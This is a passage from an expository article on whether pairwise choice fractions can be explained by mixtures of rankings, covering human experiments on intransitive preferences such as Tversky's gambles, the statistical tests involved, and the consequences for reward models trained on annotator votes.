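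The results with language models were weaker. Kim and colleagues trained a small model to name favourite colours for a simulated crowd, and the worst-served of ten groups received 8.8% of its share. Naming all ten colours equally often would have given every group at least 10%. In two further tests, the crowd was split into groups of 80% and 20%. The worst-served group received 14% of its share in one test and 50% in the other, while dividing the answers equally would have given both groups at least 62.5%. With only two options, the pairwise fraction is the group's share, so missing information can't explain these results. The cause must be the training or the measurements, which used another language model, GPT-4.1, to decide which group each answer suited.

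### What further data would show

Complete rankings would settle the question, but they are hard to collect when there are many options. If only first choices matter, we can ask people to pick their favourite from the full set.

With three options, the answers to this one extra question determine the whole mixture. Anyone who prefers b to c but doesn't pick b out of all three must hold abc. In the pattern with 70%, 80% and 80%, 80% prefer b to c, so 50% hold abc if 30% pick b out of all three, and 60% do if 20% pick b. The other five weights follow in the same way.

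With four or more options, even choices from every possible subset are not enough to determine what share of the crowd holds each ranking. Suppose that half of a shop's customers rank four products abcd, from best to worst, and half rank them badc. Whatever the shop has in stock, its sales are the same as if half ranked them abdc and half bacd. The only difference is that the people who prefer a to b also prefer c to d only in the first mixture. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) credits the general result to a 1998 survey by Fishburn. Sher and colleagues count 5,040 rankings of seven options but only 441 choice frequencies for working out the share of each ranking.

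Such choices do reveal how many people put an option in each place. An option is in second place for exactly those people who would switch to it if their favourite were unavailable. To find their share, we can withdraw each of the other options in turn and add up the resulting increases in the share of people who pick this one.

Under stronger assumptions, less data is enough to determine the mixture. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) assumes that each person's reward function is a weighted sum of known features, such as the length and politeness of a response, and that people choose with some randomness. If half of the crowd has one set of weights and the other half has the opposite weights, every pairwise fraction is ½, whatever the weights are. But if each person chooses one of three responses, those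 choices are enough to determine the distribution of weights, provided that the crowd is large and the features vary enough.

One experiment tested this with simulated users of three personality types, two of which were exact opposites. Using three-way choices instead of pairs raised the trained models' accuracy from 51.5% to 58.4% for one of the opposite types and from 55.0% to 58.4% for the other, but lowered it from 65.1% to 63.4% for the third type. Models trained on much more data with the types labelled reached 71% to 77%, so the extra option recovered only part of the missing information.

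Another solution is to record which answers came from the same person. The shop could distinguish its two possible crowds by asking each customer two questions, whether they prefer a or b and whether they prefer c or d. With three options, the share of people who prefer both a to b and b to c is the weight of abc, so two answers per person determine the mixture if everybody is consistent. A third answer tests that assumption. Among people who prefer a to b and b to c, those with the ranking abc prefer a to c, while those whose preferences form a loop prefer c to a.

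Linked answers also help account for the strength of preferences. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal which response has the highest average reward across user types. With pairs of answers from the same annotator, they can estimate how much the reward difference between two responses varies across the crowd, and use this estimate to make an approximate correction to the training.

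Asking the same person the same question twice separates lasting disagreement from chance. When 70% prefer a to b, two random people disagree 42% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues show that if people contradict their own earlier answer 12% of the time, the gap of 30 percentage points is due to lasting differences between people. The calculation assumes the two answers are independent apart from the person's lasting preference, so people who remember and repeat their first answer will make the disagreement look more lasting than it is. A "no preference" button can distinguish people whose preferences fluctuate from people who have none and choose at random, which repetition can't do.

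## Do observed human choices satisfy the conditions?

Most people's choices satisfy the conditions, as far as choice fractions can show. A 2011 reanalysis of many experiments found that violations were about as common as chance would produce. Later work weakens this result. When people chose between gambles designed to provoke violations, Bayesian analyses found strong evidence of them for about a quarter of the people. Experiments that record which answers go together have also found people who satisfy the conditions even though some of their preferences are cyclic.

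### Why samples need a statistical test

Observed fractions differ from the true ones by chance. Suppose each of the three pairs from a, b and c gets four independent votes, and all the true fractions are ½. The triangle inequalities require the fractions around the loop to sum to between 1 and 2, so between 4 and 8 of the 12 votes must agree with the loop. The number that agree behaves like the number of heads in 12 coin tosses, and the chance of three or fewer is

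(1 + 12 + 66 + 220)/4,096 = 7.3%.

Nine or more is equally likely, so 14.6% of such samples break a triangle inequality, even though the true pattern is at the centre of the polytope.

With 20 votes per pair, the share falls to 0.6%. But a larger sample doesn't help when the true pattern is on the surface of the polytope. The fractions for Jim's advisor sum to exactly 2, so her choices would break the inequality in about 45% of samples with 20 independent choices per pair. This share approaches one half as the sample grows.

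The result differs if the same four people judge all three pairs. If each has a consistent ranking and makes no mistakes, each agrees with one or two steps of the loop. Together they cast between 4 and 8 votes for those steps, so no violation can appear.

### How the tests work

The standard approach is a likelihood-ratio test. It compares the highest probability that any realizable pattern gives the observed answers with the probability they would have if the true fractions equalled the observed ones. The test statistic, G², is twice the logarithm of the second probability divided by the first. It is zero when the observed fractions are realizable.

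Suppose 14 out of 20 answers agree with each step of a loop of three, which makes three 70% majorities. The best-fitting realizable pattern has three majorities of 2/3, and G² is 0.31. Whether this is large depends on how G² varies by chance. Because the condition is an inequality, if the true pattern is on a flat facet, about half of all large samples fall inside the polytope and have a G² of zero. In the other half, G² follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The *p-value*, the chance of a G² at least this large when the true pattern is on the facet, is therefore 0.29. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which would take about 180 answers per pair with 70% majorities.

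Where several facets meet, fewer samples fall inside the polytope, and the distribution of G² is a weighted mixture of chi-square distributions. Clintin Davis-Stober published a method for finding the weights in 2009. The triangle inequalities are not sufficient for more than five options. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) compares seven moral principles, so it uses a test based on the corners of the polytope instead.

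In these tests, the pattern counts as realizable unless the data show otherwise, so a small sample passes easily. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) notes that tests of transitivity typically work this way, and develops a test for verifying that majority preferences have no cycles.

A *Bayes factor* treats the two sides more equally. It is the ratio of the probabilities that two models give to the data, averaged over all the patterns each model allows. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) compares mixtures of rankings with an unconstrained model in this way. If every table of fractions is equally likely in advance, the Bayes factor in favour of mixtures is

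(probability that the pattern is realizable, given the data) / (share of all tables that are realizable).

For five options, about 5% of all tables are realizable, so the Bayes factor for mixtures can't exceed about 20. For three options, the share is 2/3 and the limit is 1.5, so even a perfect fit is very weak evidence for mixtures. The loop of 70% majorities with 20 answers per pair has a Bayes factor of about 0.6, which is slight evidence against mixtures.

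### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence for cyclic preferences comes from an experiment that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. It used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Tversky expected some people to ignore a small difference in the chance of winning and take the larger prize, but to take the better chance when the difference was large. They would then prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but e to a.

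*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes Tversky's procedure. Eighteen students took a short pretest, and Tversky invited back the eight whose answers leaned towards this cycle. Over five weekly sessions, they chose between the gambles in each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other choices in between to make earlier answers harder to remember. After each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

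Participant 3 shows the effect most clearly. This person chose d over e all 20 times and a over d 12 times out of 20. In any mixture of rankings, a must then be above e at least 60% of the time, but they chose a over e only 5 times out of 20.

Tversky concluded that five of the eight participants significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne corrected the statistical test and found only one significant violation, while Ranyard and colleagues find three with newer methods. Even a genuine majority cycle would not rule out a mixture of rankings, though, and that takes a test of the triangle inequalities. The p-values below come from Regenwetter and colleagues and the Bayes factors from Ranyard and colleagues:

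| Participant | Triangle inequalities broken, out of 20 | p-value | Bayes factor in favour of mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.59 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.05 | below 0.01 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 16.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 18.2 |

Regenwetter and colleagues count only participant 3 as a significant violation. They suggest that even this violation may be due to chance, since Tversky picked these eight people for their apparent cycles.

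The two measures disagree about participant 1. The observed fractions are close enough to a realizable pattern that sampling error could explain the gap, and the p-value measures only that. But the realizable pattern lies where several facets of the polytope meet, and most of the tables around it are not realizable, so only about 8% of samples from it would fall inside the polytope. If we give all tables equal weight in advance, participant 1's true pattern is therefore probably not realizable.

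### The 2011 reanalysis

Regenwetter and colleagues also tested 107 data sets from other studies, each of which pooled the answers of many people. Twelve were outside the polytope, four of them significantly. With a 5% threshold, chance alone could produce about five significant violations.

This is weaker support for mixtures than it seems. A correct test rejects 5% of the time if the true pattern is on the surface of the polytope, and less often if it is inside. Also, if the same people answer about every pair, their fractions satisfy the triangle inequalities more often than independent votes would, as the example with four people shows. Regenwetter and colleagues discuss the pooled data only briefly because some of the studies let people change earlier answers, so the answers may not be independent.

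Their own experiment avoids several of these problems. They recruited 18 students without a pretest and gave them three sets of five gambles. One set used Tversky's gambles with prizes in 2007 dollars, another had gambles that were all worth the same on average, and the third had prizes such as sandwiches, film rentals and paperbacks. Each student chose 20 times from every pair, with unrelated gambles in between.

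| Gambles | Students tested | Outside the polytope | Significantly outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky's, updated | 18 | 4 | 1 |
| Equal average value | 18 | 8 | 1 |
| Non-cash prizes | 18 | 6 | 0 |

The same student produced both significant violations. Two rejections in 54 tests is 3.7%, again below the 5% threshold.

The test can detect large violations. Regenwetter and colleagues drew 1,000 unrealizable patterns at random and simulated 20 answers per pair for each. The test rejected 76.6% of the simulated data sets, and none fell inside the polytope. But most random tables of ten fractions are far from realizable. Twenty answers per pair are usually too few to detect a pattern just outside the polytope, such as a loop of 70% majorities.

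*Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* (2025) cites the reanalysis for the view that violations are relatively scarce. Animals were a partial exception, as four of 12 birds in one of the older studies significantly violated the triangle inequalities. The same article recommends reporting an "intransitivity ratio" with any ranking derived from pairwise choices. The reanalysis gives a reason for caution with such measures, because counts of cyclic answers are a poor guide to whether a mixture fits. On the updated Tversky gambles, the student with the significant violation gave 29 cyclic triples of answers. Twelve data sets without a significant violation had more cyclic triples, and six of those twelve fit a mixture perfectly.

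*Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* (Yu, Dana and Kable, 2022) applied the same test to 13 people with damage to a frontal brain region involved in judging value, 10 with other frontal damage and 20 healthy people. Each person chose 15 times between the items in every pair within a set of five artworks, a set of five chocolate bars and a set of five gambles. As in earlier studies, people with the first kind of damage gave more cyclic answers. Yet none of these 13 people significantly violated the triangle inequalities in any category, which suggests that their preferences vary more but are still transitive at any given moment.

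Across all 43 people, six of the 129 tests (4.7%) were significant. Five of these six were among the 43 tests on gambles. If each test had a 5% chance of being significant, five or more of 43 would be significant about 6% of the time, so the excess for gambles is suggestive but not conclusive.

### What pair fractions can hide

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, accepts that a majority cycle doesn't show that anyone's preferences are cyclic, but argues that the triangle inequalities have a similar flaw. The test uses only one fraction per pair and ignores which answers were given together. A person can therefore pass without ever having a consistent ranking, like the crowds with opposite cycles in the previous section. In Birnbaum's example, the person holds one cycle in 66 of 100 rounds and the reverse cycle in the other 34, so the fractions around the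 loop are all 66% and the person passes.

If all the answers are cyclic, they pass only when each direction accounts for between one third and two thirds of the rounds. Tversky's theory predicts cycles in one direction only, and someone who always answered that way would fail badly. But a one-way cycle can also go unnoticed when it alternates with consistent rankings. If a person holds the cycle half of the time and rankings such as acb, which agree with only one step of it, the other half, the sum is

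0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2,

which is just within the limit.

Mistakes make cycles even harder to detect because they pull every fraction towards ½. In a made-up data set from Birnbaum, a person truly has cyclic preferences about two thirds of the time and the ranking acb otherwise. Without mistakes, the fractions around the loop would sum to about 2.32. If the person gives the wrong answer about 20% of the time, the sum falls to 1.99 and the data satisfy the conditions.

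Mistakes can also make someone with a single fixed ranking fail the test, as in the example of Bob's advisor.

Birnbaum's other main objection is to the assumption that each answer is an independent draw. The p-value calculation requires independence, since answers that repeat one another carry less information than independent ones. The mixture doesn't require it. Jim's advisor, for example, keeps the same ranking all day, so two choices on the same day would be closely related.

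Birnbaum presents two kinds of evidence against independence. In one experiment, 327 people chose between each pair of gambles twice, and 71 changed their answer on the first pair. If answers were independent draws from the pooled fractions, we would expect about 146 to change. This mainly shows that people differ from one another. A mixture allows for that, but it affects a test on pooled data. The second kind of evidence comes from comparing each student's answers across rounds in the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues. For 15 of the 18 students, the answers in two rounds tended to be less alike the further apart the rounds were. If similarity were equally likely to rise or fall as the rounds got further apart, 15 or more students would show this pattern only 0.4% of the time.

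Gradual change of this kind doesn't by itself move a person's choice fractions outside the polytope. An average of realizable patterns is realizable, so the long-run fractions still satisfy the conditions if each pair comes up equally often throughout the experiment. But the change makes the calculated p-values unreliable.

Two methods of analysis gave different results for one student in the experiment. On four of Tversky's updated gambles, the student preferred a to b 90% of the time, b to c 85%, c to d 80% and d to a 80%. These fractions sum to 3.35, more than the limit of 3 for a loop of four. The test by Regenwetter and colleagues gave a p-value of 0.09, so they did not count the excess as a violation. Birnbaum looked at each round separately and found the complete cycle in 12 of the 20. With independent draws from a mixture, the chance of a complete cycle in one round is at most (3/4)⁴,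 or 31.6%. At that rate, the probability of 12 or more such rounds is 0.8%. Birnbaum adds that there are five ways to pick four gambles out of five, so this result may still be a coincidence.

### The true-and-error model

Birnbaum's alternative, the *true-and-error model*, assumes that a person's preferences stay fixed during a short session but may change between sessions. The preferences may be cyclic, and the person sometimes makes mistakes when answering. To separate mistakes from real changes in preference, the experimenter asks about every pair twice in each session.

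If the error rate for a pair is e, a person gives two different answers when exactly one of them is a mistake, so the chance of a switch is

2e(1 − e).

For example, if 18% of repeated answers differ, the error rate e is 10%. For the first pair in the experiment with 327 people, the model estimates that 72% truly prefer the safer gamble and that the error rate is 12%. It therefore predicts about 69 switches, close to the 71 observed.

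With three options, each person answers six questions per session, so there are 2⁶ = 64 sets of answers. The model uses three error rates and the shares of the eight possible patterns of true preference to predict how often each set occurs. Six of these patterns are rankings and two are cycles. Researchers fit the model once with all eight patterns and once without the cycles. If the fit is much worse without the cycles, some of the true preferences are probably cyclic.

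*Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) applied this method to 22 students, who each completed 30 sessions. The gambles resembled the nontransitive dice described earlier. One had equal chances of paying 15, 15 or 3 dollars, one always paid 10, and one had equal chances of paying 27, 5 or 5. If the gambles are played independently, the first beats the second and the second beats the third, each with probability 2/3, but the third beats the first with probability 5/9. Anyone who always picks the likelier winner therefore has cyclic preferences.

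Most students were consistent, but seven showed significant evidence of cycles at least part of the time. Only one appeared to follow the likelier-winner rule throughout. Three of the seven satisfied the triangle inequalities perfectly, so no test based on pair fractions could have detected their cycles. One of these three gave mostly consistent answers for about 20 sessions, then gave the same cycle for all four sets of gambles in each of the last eight sessions. Over the whole experiment, this student's fractions around the loop summed to between 1.52 and 1.78.

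Three students, including this one, gave answers that differed from the true-and-error model's predictions by more than chance would explain. But this student's cycles are plain from the raw answers, without any model.

### The reply to Birnbaum

In *Reply* (2013), Cha, Choi and colleagues, including Regenwetter, defend the assumption of independence. They report that the data from the 2011 experiment easily pass Smith and Batchelder's established test of independence. They also object that the tests Birnbaum used have unknown false-alarm rates, and that the results do not replicate within the same participants. Birnbaum responds that in Cha and colleagues' own simulations, the false-alarm rate was 4.7% when the nominal rate was 5%, which would make the evidence against independence slightly stronger.

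Regenwetter and colleagues had already conceded that a mixture containing cyclic preferences might fit the same data. They argue that a rival has to do very well to compete with mixtures of rankings, which fit so many data sets even though only about 5% of all tables over five options are realizable. This is a good reason to prefer mixtures of rankings as a description of the fractions, but it doesn't tell us whether a particular person's preferences are cyclic. The 2021 experiment shows that some people who pass do have cycles.

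The two sides disagree more about methods than about Tversky's gambles. Birnbaum also sees very little evidence for the kind of cycle that Tversky reported. In the experiment with 327 people, an estimate using the true-and-error model was that about 1% had truly cyclic preferences over the three gambles analyzed.

### Ties and indifference

Nearly all these experiments forced people to choose, even if they had no preference. If a person tosses a coin to decide between two tied options, they choose each one half the time. Breaking the ties in one order half the time and in the reverse order the other half gives the same fractions, so a mixture of rankings can still reproduce these choices.

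A person's choice fractions may not be realizable if the person has no preference about many pairs but is not simply indifferent between equally good options. For example, someone might prefer each v in the earlier six-option counterexample to the two u's with different numbers, and toss a coin for every other pair. These preferences are transitive, but they produce the same fractions as the counterexample, which no mixture can reproduce. This cannot happen with five or fewer options, because two rankings are always enough to express such preferences.

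Choosing by coin toss also makes the test easier to pass. Song and colleagues observed this when they gave Tversky's gambles and similar ones to 20 language models, whose choice probabilities they could read directly, without sampling error. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes outputs more random, increased the average number of passes from 25.2 to 28.1 out of 30. They attribute the increase to fractions moving towards ½, not to more coherent preferences. They also report that the models violated transitivity far more often than people do with these gambles. About two thirds of the models' 330 majority cycles ran in the direction Tversky predicted for humans.

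An experimenter can instead offer "no preference" as an answer. The components are then weak orders (rankings that may have ties), of which there are 13 for three options and 541 for five. The triangle inequality p(a,b) + p(b,c) − p(a,c) ≤ 1 still holds, but the condition

p(a,c) ≤ p(a,b) + p(b,c)

no longer follows from it and needs a separate check. It holds because anyone who ranks a above c must put b below a or above c. For example, if 10% prefer a to b and 10% prefer b to c, at most 20% can prefer a to c. Real preferences could break this rule if people fail to notice two small differences but do notice their sum.

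In a separate 2010 study, Regenwetter and Davis-Stober tested mixtures of weak orders on people's choices between five options, with "no preference" as an allowed answer. Regenwetter and colleagues report that the mixtures also fit these choices.

*Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research* used simpler methods but reached a similar result. In this study, 94 students compared motives in pairs, judging which was more important to them or whether both were equally important. Of the 94, 55 had no violations, and the average rate was 4% of triples. Someone who picked among the three answers at random would violate transitivity in 14 of every 27 triples, or 52%. These counts of inconsistent answers come from single questionnaires, so they don't test a mixture, but they suggest that most students' answers were close to a ranking with ties.

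### Evidence that some violations are real

Ranyard and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's experiment together with four replications, and argue that some people do violate the triangle inequalities systematically. In their main model, a person weighs the advantage of one gamble in prize money against its disadvantage in the chance of winning. If two of Tversky's gambles are d steps apart in the list, the probability p of choosing the one with the larger prize satisfies

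ln(p/(1 − p)) = A + Bd,

where A and B are numbers that describe the person. If A is positive and B is negative, the person favours the larger prize between neighbours but may favour the better chance between gambles that are further apart.

For Tversky's participant 1, the best values are A = 2.52 and B = −0.98. The model then predicts an 82.3% preference for the larger prize between neighbours, and an 80.2% preference for the better chance between the two extremes. Around the loop of all five gambles, these fractions sum to

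4 × 0.823 + 0.802 = 4.09,

slightly above the limit of 4 for any mixture of rankings.

Ranyard and colleagues compared this model, and a version with a sudden switch at some distance, with an unconstrained model. The table counts the people for whom a version that breaks the triangle inequalities did best in likelihood-ratio tests or had strong support from Bayes factors:

| Experiment | People with data | Likelihood-ratio tests | Bayes factors |
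|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky (1969) | 8, chosen by pretest | 3 | 3 |
| Montgomery (1977) | 5, chosen by pretest | 4 | 4 |
| Kalenscher and others (2010) | 30 | 5 | 11 |
| Regenwetter and others (2011) | 18 | 0 | 1 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014) | 29 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 90 | 18 | 27 |

Leaving out the two experiments that selected people by pretest, the Bayes factors support violations for 20 of 77 people, or 26%. (Kalenscher's group had classified their participants with an index of intransitivity. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, criticized the index because it isn't based on a model of choice, but the counts in the table don't depend on it.)

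A test of the triangle inequalities would not necessarily reject mixtures for all the people counted here. A model with only two adjustable numbers can fit well even when its predicted pattern lies just outside the polytope, as it does for participant 1, and a nearby realizable pattern may fit almost as well. But according to Ranyard and colleagues, earlier Bayesian analyses of these five experiments tested mixtures of rankings directly and found strong evidence against them for about a quarter of participants.

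The cycles are also fairly predictable. In four of the experiments, Ranyard and colleagues used each person's answers in one set of choices to predict whether a model with a majority cycle would best fit their answers in another set. By the likelihood-ratio tests, such a model fit best for 19 of the 29 people for whom they predicted it would, and for 4 of the 31 others with data. Sampling error alone would not carry over from one set to another. But a mixture of rankings can also produce a stable majority cycle, so these predictions show that the cycles are systematic, but not that they break the triangle inequalities.

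## What do the limits mean for reward models trained on annotator votes?

A weighted set of reward functions can match annotators' votes exactly only if the votes on each prompt form a pattern that a mixture of rankings can reproduce. For a single reward function to match them, the votes must meet a much stricter condition. Most datasets used to train weighted sets of reward functions compare too few responses per prompt to test the limit on these sets. Models that directly predict the result of each pairwise comparison can fit any pattern, but their predictions may leave no clear best response.

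### One reward function or several

Chatbot developers usually train one reward function on everybody's votes. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this as fitting a single score whose implied probabilities approximate the preference fractions in the population. At a minimum, the function should give a higher score to whichever response the majority prefers. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, ties aside, some reward function does this if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. In a cycle, each response would need a higher score than the next, and the last a higher score than the first, which is impossible. Without a cycle, the majorities put the responses in order, and the function can score them by position.

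Liu and colleagues also show that if at least three labelers each hold a random ranking, cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. This is because a random ranking orders non-overlapping groups of three responses independently. With three labelers, each group has a 1/18 chance of forming a cycle. With 100 responses, there are 33 such groups, and the chance that none of them forms a cycle is (17/18)³³, or 15%. The chance of a cycle is therefore at least 85%. With 300 responses, it is at least 99.7%.

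The result also covers the *Luce model*, in which each response has a weight and those with higher weights tend to rank higher. Each labeler's ranking is filled from the top down, and the chance that a remaining response comes next is proportional to its weight. In the whole population, the share of labelers who rank one response above another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is a Bradley–Terry model, so the population's majorities have no cycle. The cycles in this model come from using a small panel, and a panel of three labelers can have one even if a single reward function describes the population perfectly.

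Liu and colleagues conclude that developers should model pairwise preferences directly instead of using rewards, but their theorems show only that one reward function may not be enough. Every labeler in the theorems has a consistent ranking, so a set with one reward function per labeler reproduces all of these cycles.

### Mixtures of Bradley–Terry models

A mixture of Bradley–Terry models can't produce patterns outside the polytope, because every Bradley–Terry model is itself a mixture of rankings. This is true even though each model gives the lower-scoring response some chance of winning.

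*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses a standard way of generating Bradley–Terry choices. The annotator adds independent Gumbel noise to each response's score and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between two such noise terms follows a logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley–Terry formula. Each draw of the noise also ranks all the responses, so this is a random utility model.

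For example, suppose that a beats b with probability 2/3, b beats c with probability 2/3, and a beats c with probability 4/5. These fractions fit a Bradley–Terry model, and the following crowd produces them too:

| Ranking | Share of the crowd |
|---|---|
| abc | 38.1% |
| bac | 22.9% |
| acb | 19.0% |
| cab | 9.5% |
| bca | 5.7% |
| cba | 4.8% |

Each Bradley–Terry model is a mixture of rankings, so a mixture of Bradley–Terry models is also a mixture of rankings. It therefore stays inside the linear ordering polytope no matter how many components it has.

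Mixtures of Bradley–Terry models can produce every pattern strictly inside the polytope. A Bradley–Terry model with large gaps between scores behaves almost exactly like a ranking, so mixtures can get as close as we like to every corner. They can't reach the surface, because finite scores give every ranking at least a small probability. For instance, they can approach a loop of three 2/3 majorities but can't produce it exactly.

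Using graded probabilities can still reduce the number of components a mixture needs. A single Bradley–Terry model with ten scores produces 45 different fractions if the gaps between the scores all differ. Matching those fractions exactly may take as many as 46 rankings.

### A loop of 90% majorities

Suppose that 90% of votes favour a over b, 90% favour b over c, and 90% favour c over a. These fractions sum to 2.7, but in any mixture of rankings they sum to at most 2, so the errors add up to at least 0.7. By symmetry, the best fit spreads the errors evenly and predicts 2/3 for each majority, which leaves an error of 0.23 on every pair however many components the mixture has.

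| Model | Fitted fractions | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking | 1, 1, 0 | 0.277 |
| One Bradley–Terry model | ½, ½, ½ | 0.160 |
| Any mixture of rankings | ⅔, ⅔, ⅔ | 0.054 |
| A separate prediction for each pair | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 |

Mixtures of Bradley–Terry models can get as close as we like to the third row.

The second row assumes that the training data contain all three pairs equally often. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that standard training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true fractions, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. When no such model fits, the choice of pairs therefore affects the result. Pásztor and colleagues give an extreme case for a majority cycle. With the same annotators, the trained reward function puts a first if the data leave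 out the comparison between c and a, but puts b first if they leave out the comparison between a and b.

A good fit can also be an artefact of how developers build the dataset. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model always fits if the winner and the loser in each comparison are independent draws from two separate sources. For example, a developer might pair responses from a strong chatbot with responses from a weak one and label the strong one's as the winners. The model would then fit well whatever people prefer.

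### Random errors

If annotators sometimes press the wrong button, the observed fractions differ from their true preferences. Suppose the error rate is e on every pair. A true fraction p then becomes

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = ½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½).

Every fraction moves towards ½ by the same proportion, so the pattern moves in a straight line towards the centre of the polytope. Because the polytope is convex, a pattern that starts inside it stays inside.

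Errors that differ from pair to pair can turn a pattern that a mixture of rankings can reproduce into one it can't, as they may have done for Bob's advisor. With a separate error rate for each pair, one ranking can reproduce every pattern without a majority cycle if each error rate equals the minority's share. This model has one adjustable error rate for each fraction, so its perfect fit is not evidence that annotators share one ranking. It can't produce the loop of 90% majorities unless people are wrong more than half the time on some pair. Smaller error rates move each fraction towards ½, so the true fractions would also have to be at least 90%.

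In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) use a mixture of Bradley–Terry models with equal error, meaning that each component has some probability of choosing by coin toss, and that probability is the same for every pair. They asked seven language models to compare all 1,225 pairs from each of several sets of 50 items. The language models judged which joke was funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city was larger and which isotope had the longer half-life.

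A test of strong stochastic transitivity ruled out a single list of scores in nearly every case, and the mixture often predicted held-out choices better than a single Bradley–Terry model did. The effective number of components, which counts small components less, ranged from 1.0 to 4.9 and was about 2.6 for human answers to the car dilemmas. The largest figures are uncertain because the method became less reliable with five components in simulations with known answers.

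Chawla and colleagues interpret the components as coherent perspectives within a model, but this may not hold for all of them. OLMo 3 7B had an effective number of 4.9 when comparing city populations, which have one correct order, so its components there may be different patterns of mistakes. Mixtures also predicted the choices better than a narrower model did, but this doesn't show that the choices are realizable, because both models stay inside the polytope.

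### When annotators compare only some pairs

Annotators seldom compare every pair of responses. Suppose for now that reward functions are unrestricted, so a function's ranking of the responses to one prompt doesn't limit its ranking for another. Comparisons on different prompts then don't constrain one another, because we can find a mixture for each prompt separately and combine the mixtures by drawing a ranking at random from each one.

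If each prompt has only one pair of responses, a mixture of reward functions can reproduce any set of votes. With four annotators per pair, three reward functions are enough for an exact match. The first, with weight ½, always prefers the majority's choice (or either response in a tie). The second, with weight ¼, prefers that response only if at least three annotators do, and the third, also with weight ¼, only if all four do. Together they give that response a weight of ½ for a tie, ¾ for three votes and 1 for four. A poor fit on such data therefore cannot be due to cyclic preferences. Training can still be difficult, because a useful reward function has to predict the votes from the text of new responses.

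When annotators compare more pairs per prompt, we can draw a dot for each response and a line between each pair they compared. If the lines contain no loop, all fractions are still possible, since any set of answers agrees with some ranking. For every loop of k lines, the fractions must sum to at most k − 1 in either direction around the loop.

These loop inequalities are sufficient whenever the graph is *planar*, meaning we can draw it without lines crossing. The proof combines the bet against the crowd with a 1978 theorem by Cláudio Lucchesi and Daniel Younger. *Acyclic Subgraphs of Planar Digraphs* (2014) states the version for planar graphs whose lines are one-way arrows: the smallest number of arrows we must remove to break every loop equals the largest number of loops that share no arrow. *The Star Dichromatic Number* (2018) explains that the result also holds when arrows have weights,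 so there can be several copies of the same arrow.

Suppose that a trader sells W tickets on compared pairs, at most one direction per pair, and that all the loop inequalities hold.

1. Draw an arrow from a to b for each ticket that pays out if a is above b. Copies of a ticket run side by side, so the drawing stays planar.
2. Let M be the largest number of loops that share no ticket. By the theorem, we can remove M tickets and break every loop. Some ranking agrees with all the remaining tickets, so it pays out at least W − M dollars.
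3. A loop of k tickets brings in at most k − 1 dollars, by its loop inequality. Every ticket outside the M loops brings in at most $1. The trader therefore collects at most W − M dollars in total.

The trader can never be certain of a profit, so the pattern is realizable.

The result agrees with what we already know for small numbers of options. The graph of all six pairs among four responses is planar, and the triangle inequalities are sufficient there. They are also sufficient for all ten pairs among five responses, whose graph isn't planar, so planarity is not necessary. Loop inequalities are not sufficient for the nine pairs that connect three responses to three others, which form a non-planar graph. The 3-fence inequality uses exactly these nine pairs. Even if we delete all other pairs from the earlier six-option counterexample, it violates this inequality while satisfying every loop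 inequality. *The Möbius game and other Bell tests for relativity* (2023) also finds that loop inequalities are insufficient in general for a closely related polytope. *Exact Localisations of Feedback Sets* (2017) notes that researchers have no good description of all the non-planar graphs for which such inequalities are sufficient.

Planar comparisons are also easy to test, whereas the general problem is NP-hard. If the arrow from a to b has length 1 − p(a,b), the loop inequalities require every loop to have a length of at least 1, which a standard shortest-path algorithm can check quickly. A planar graph on n dots has at most 3n − 6 lines when n is at least three, so a developer with eight responses per prompt could ask about up to 18 of the 28 pairs while keeping the graph planar.

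### When the reward functions are restricted

Reward functions used in practice can't always produce every possible ranking of a set of responses. A common design describes each response by d numbers, called *features*, and scores it with a weighted sum of them. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proves that these *linear* rewards can match any ranking of up to d + 1 responses, provided the features have no special alignment, such as three responses on a line. Under these conditions, sets of linear reward functions can reproduce every realizable pattern.

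With more responses, some rankings become impossible. Two features allow at most n(n − 1) rankings of n responses, which is 12 out of 24 for four responses and 90 out of about 3.6 million for ten.

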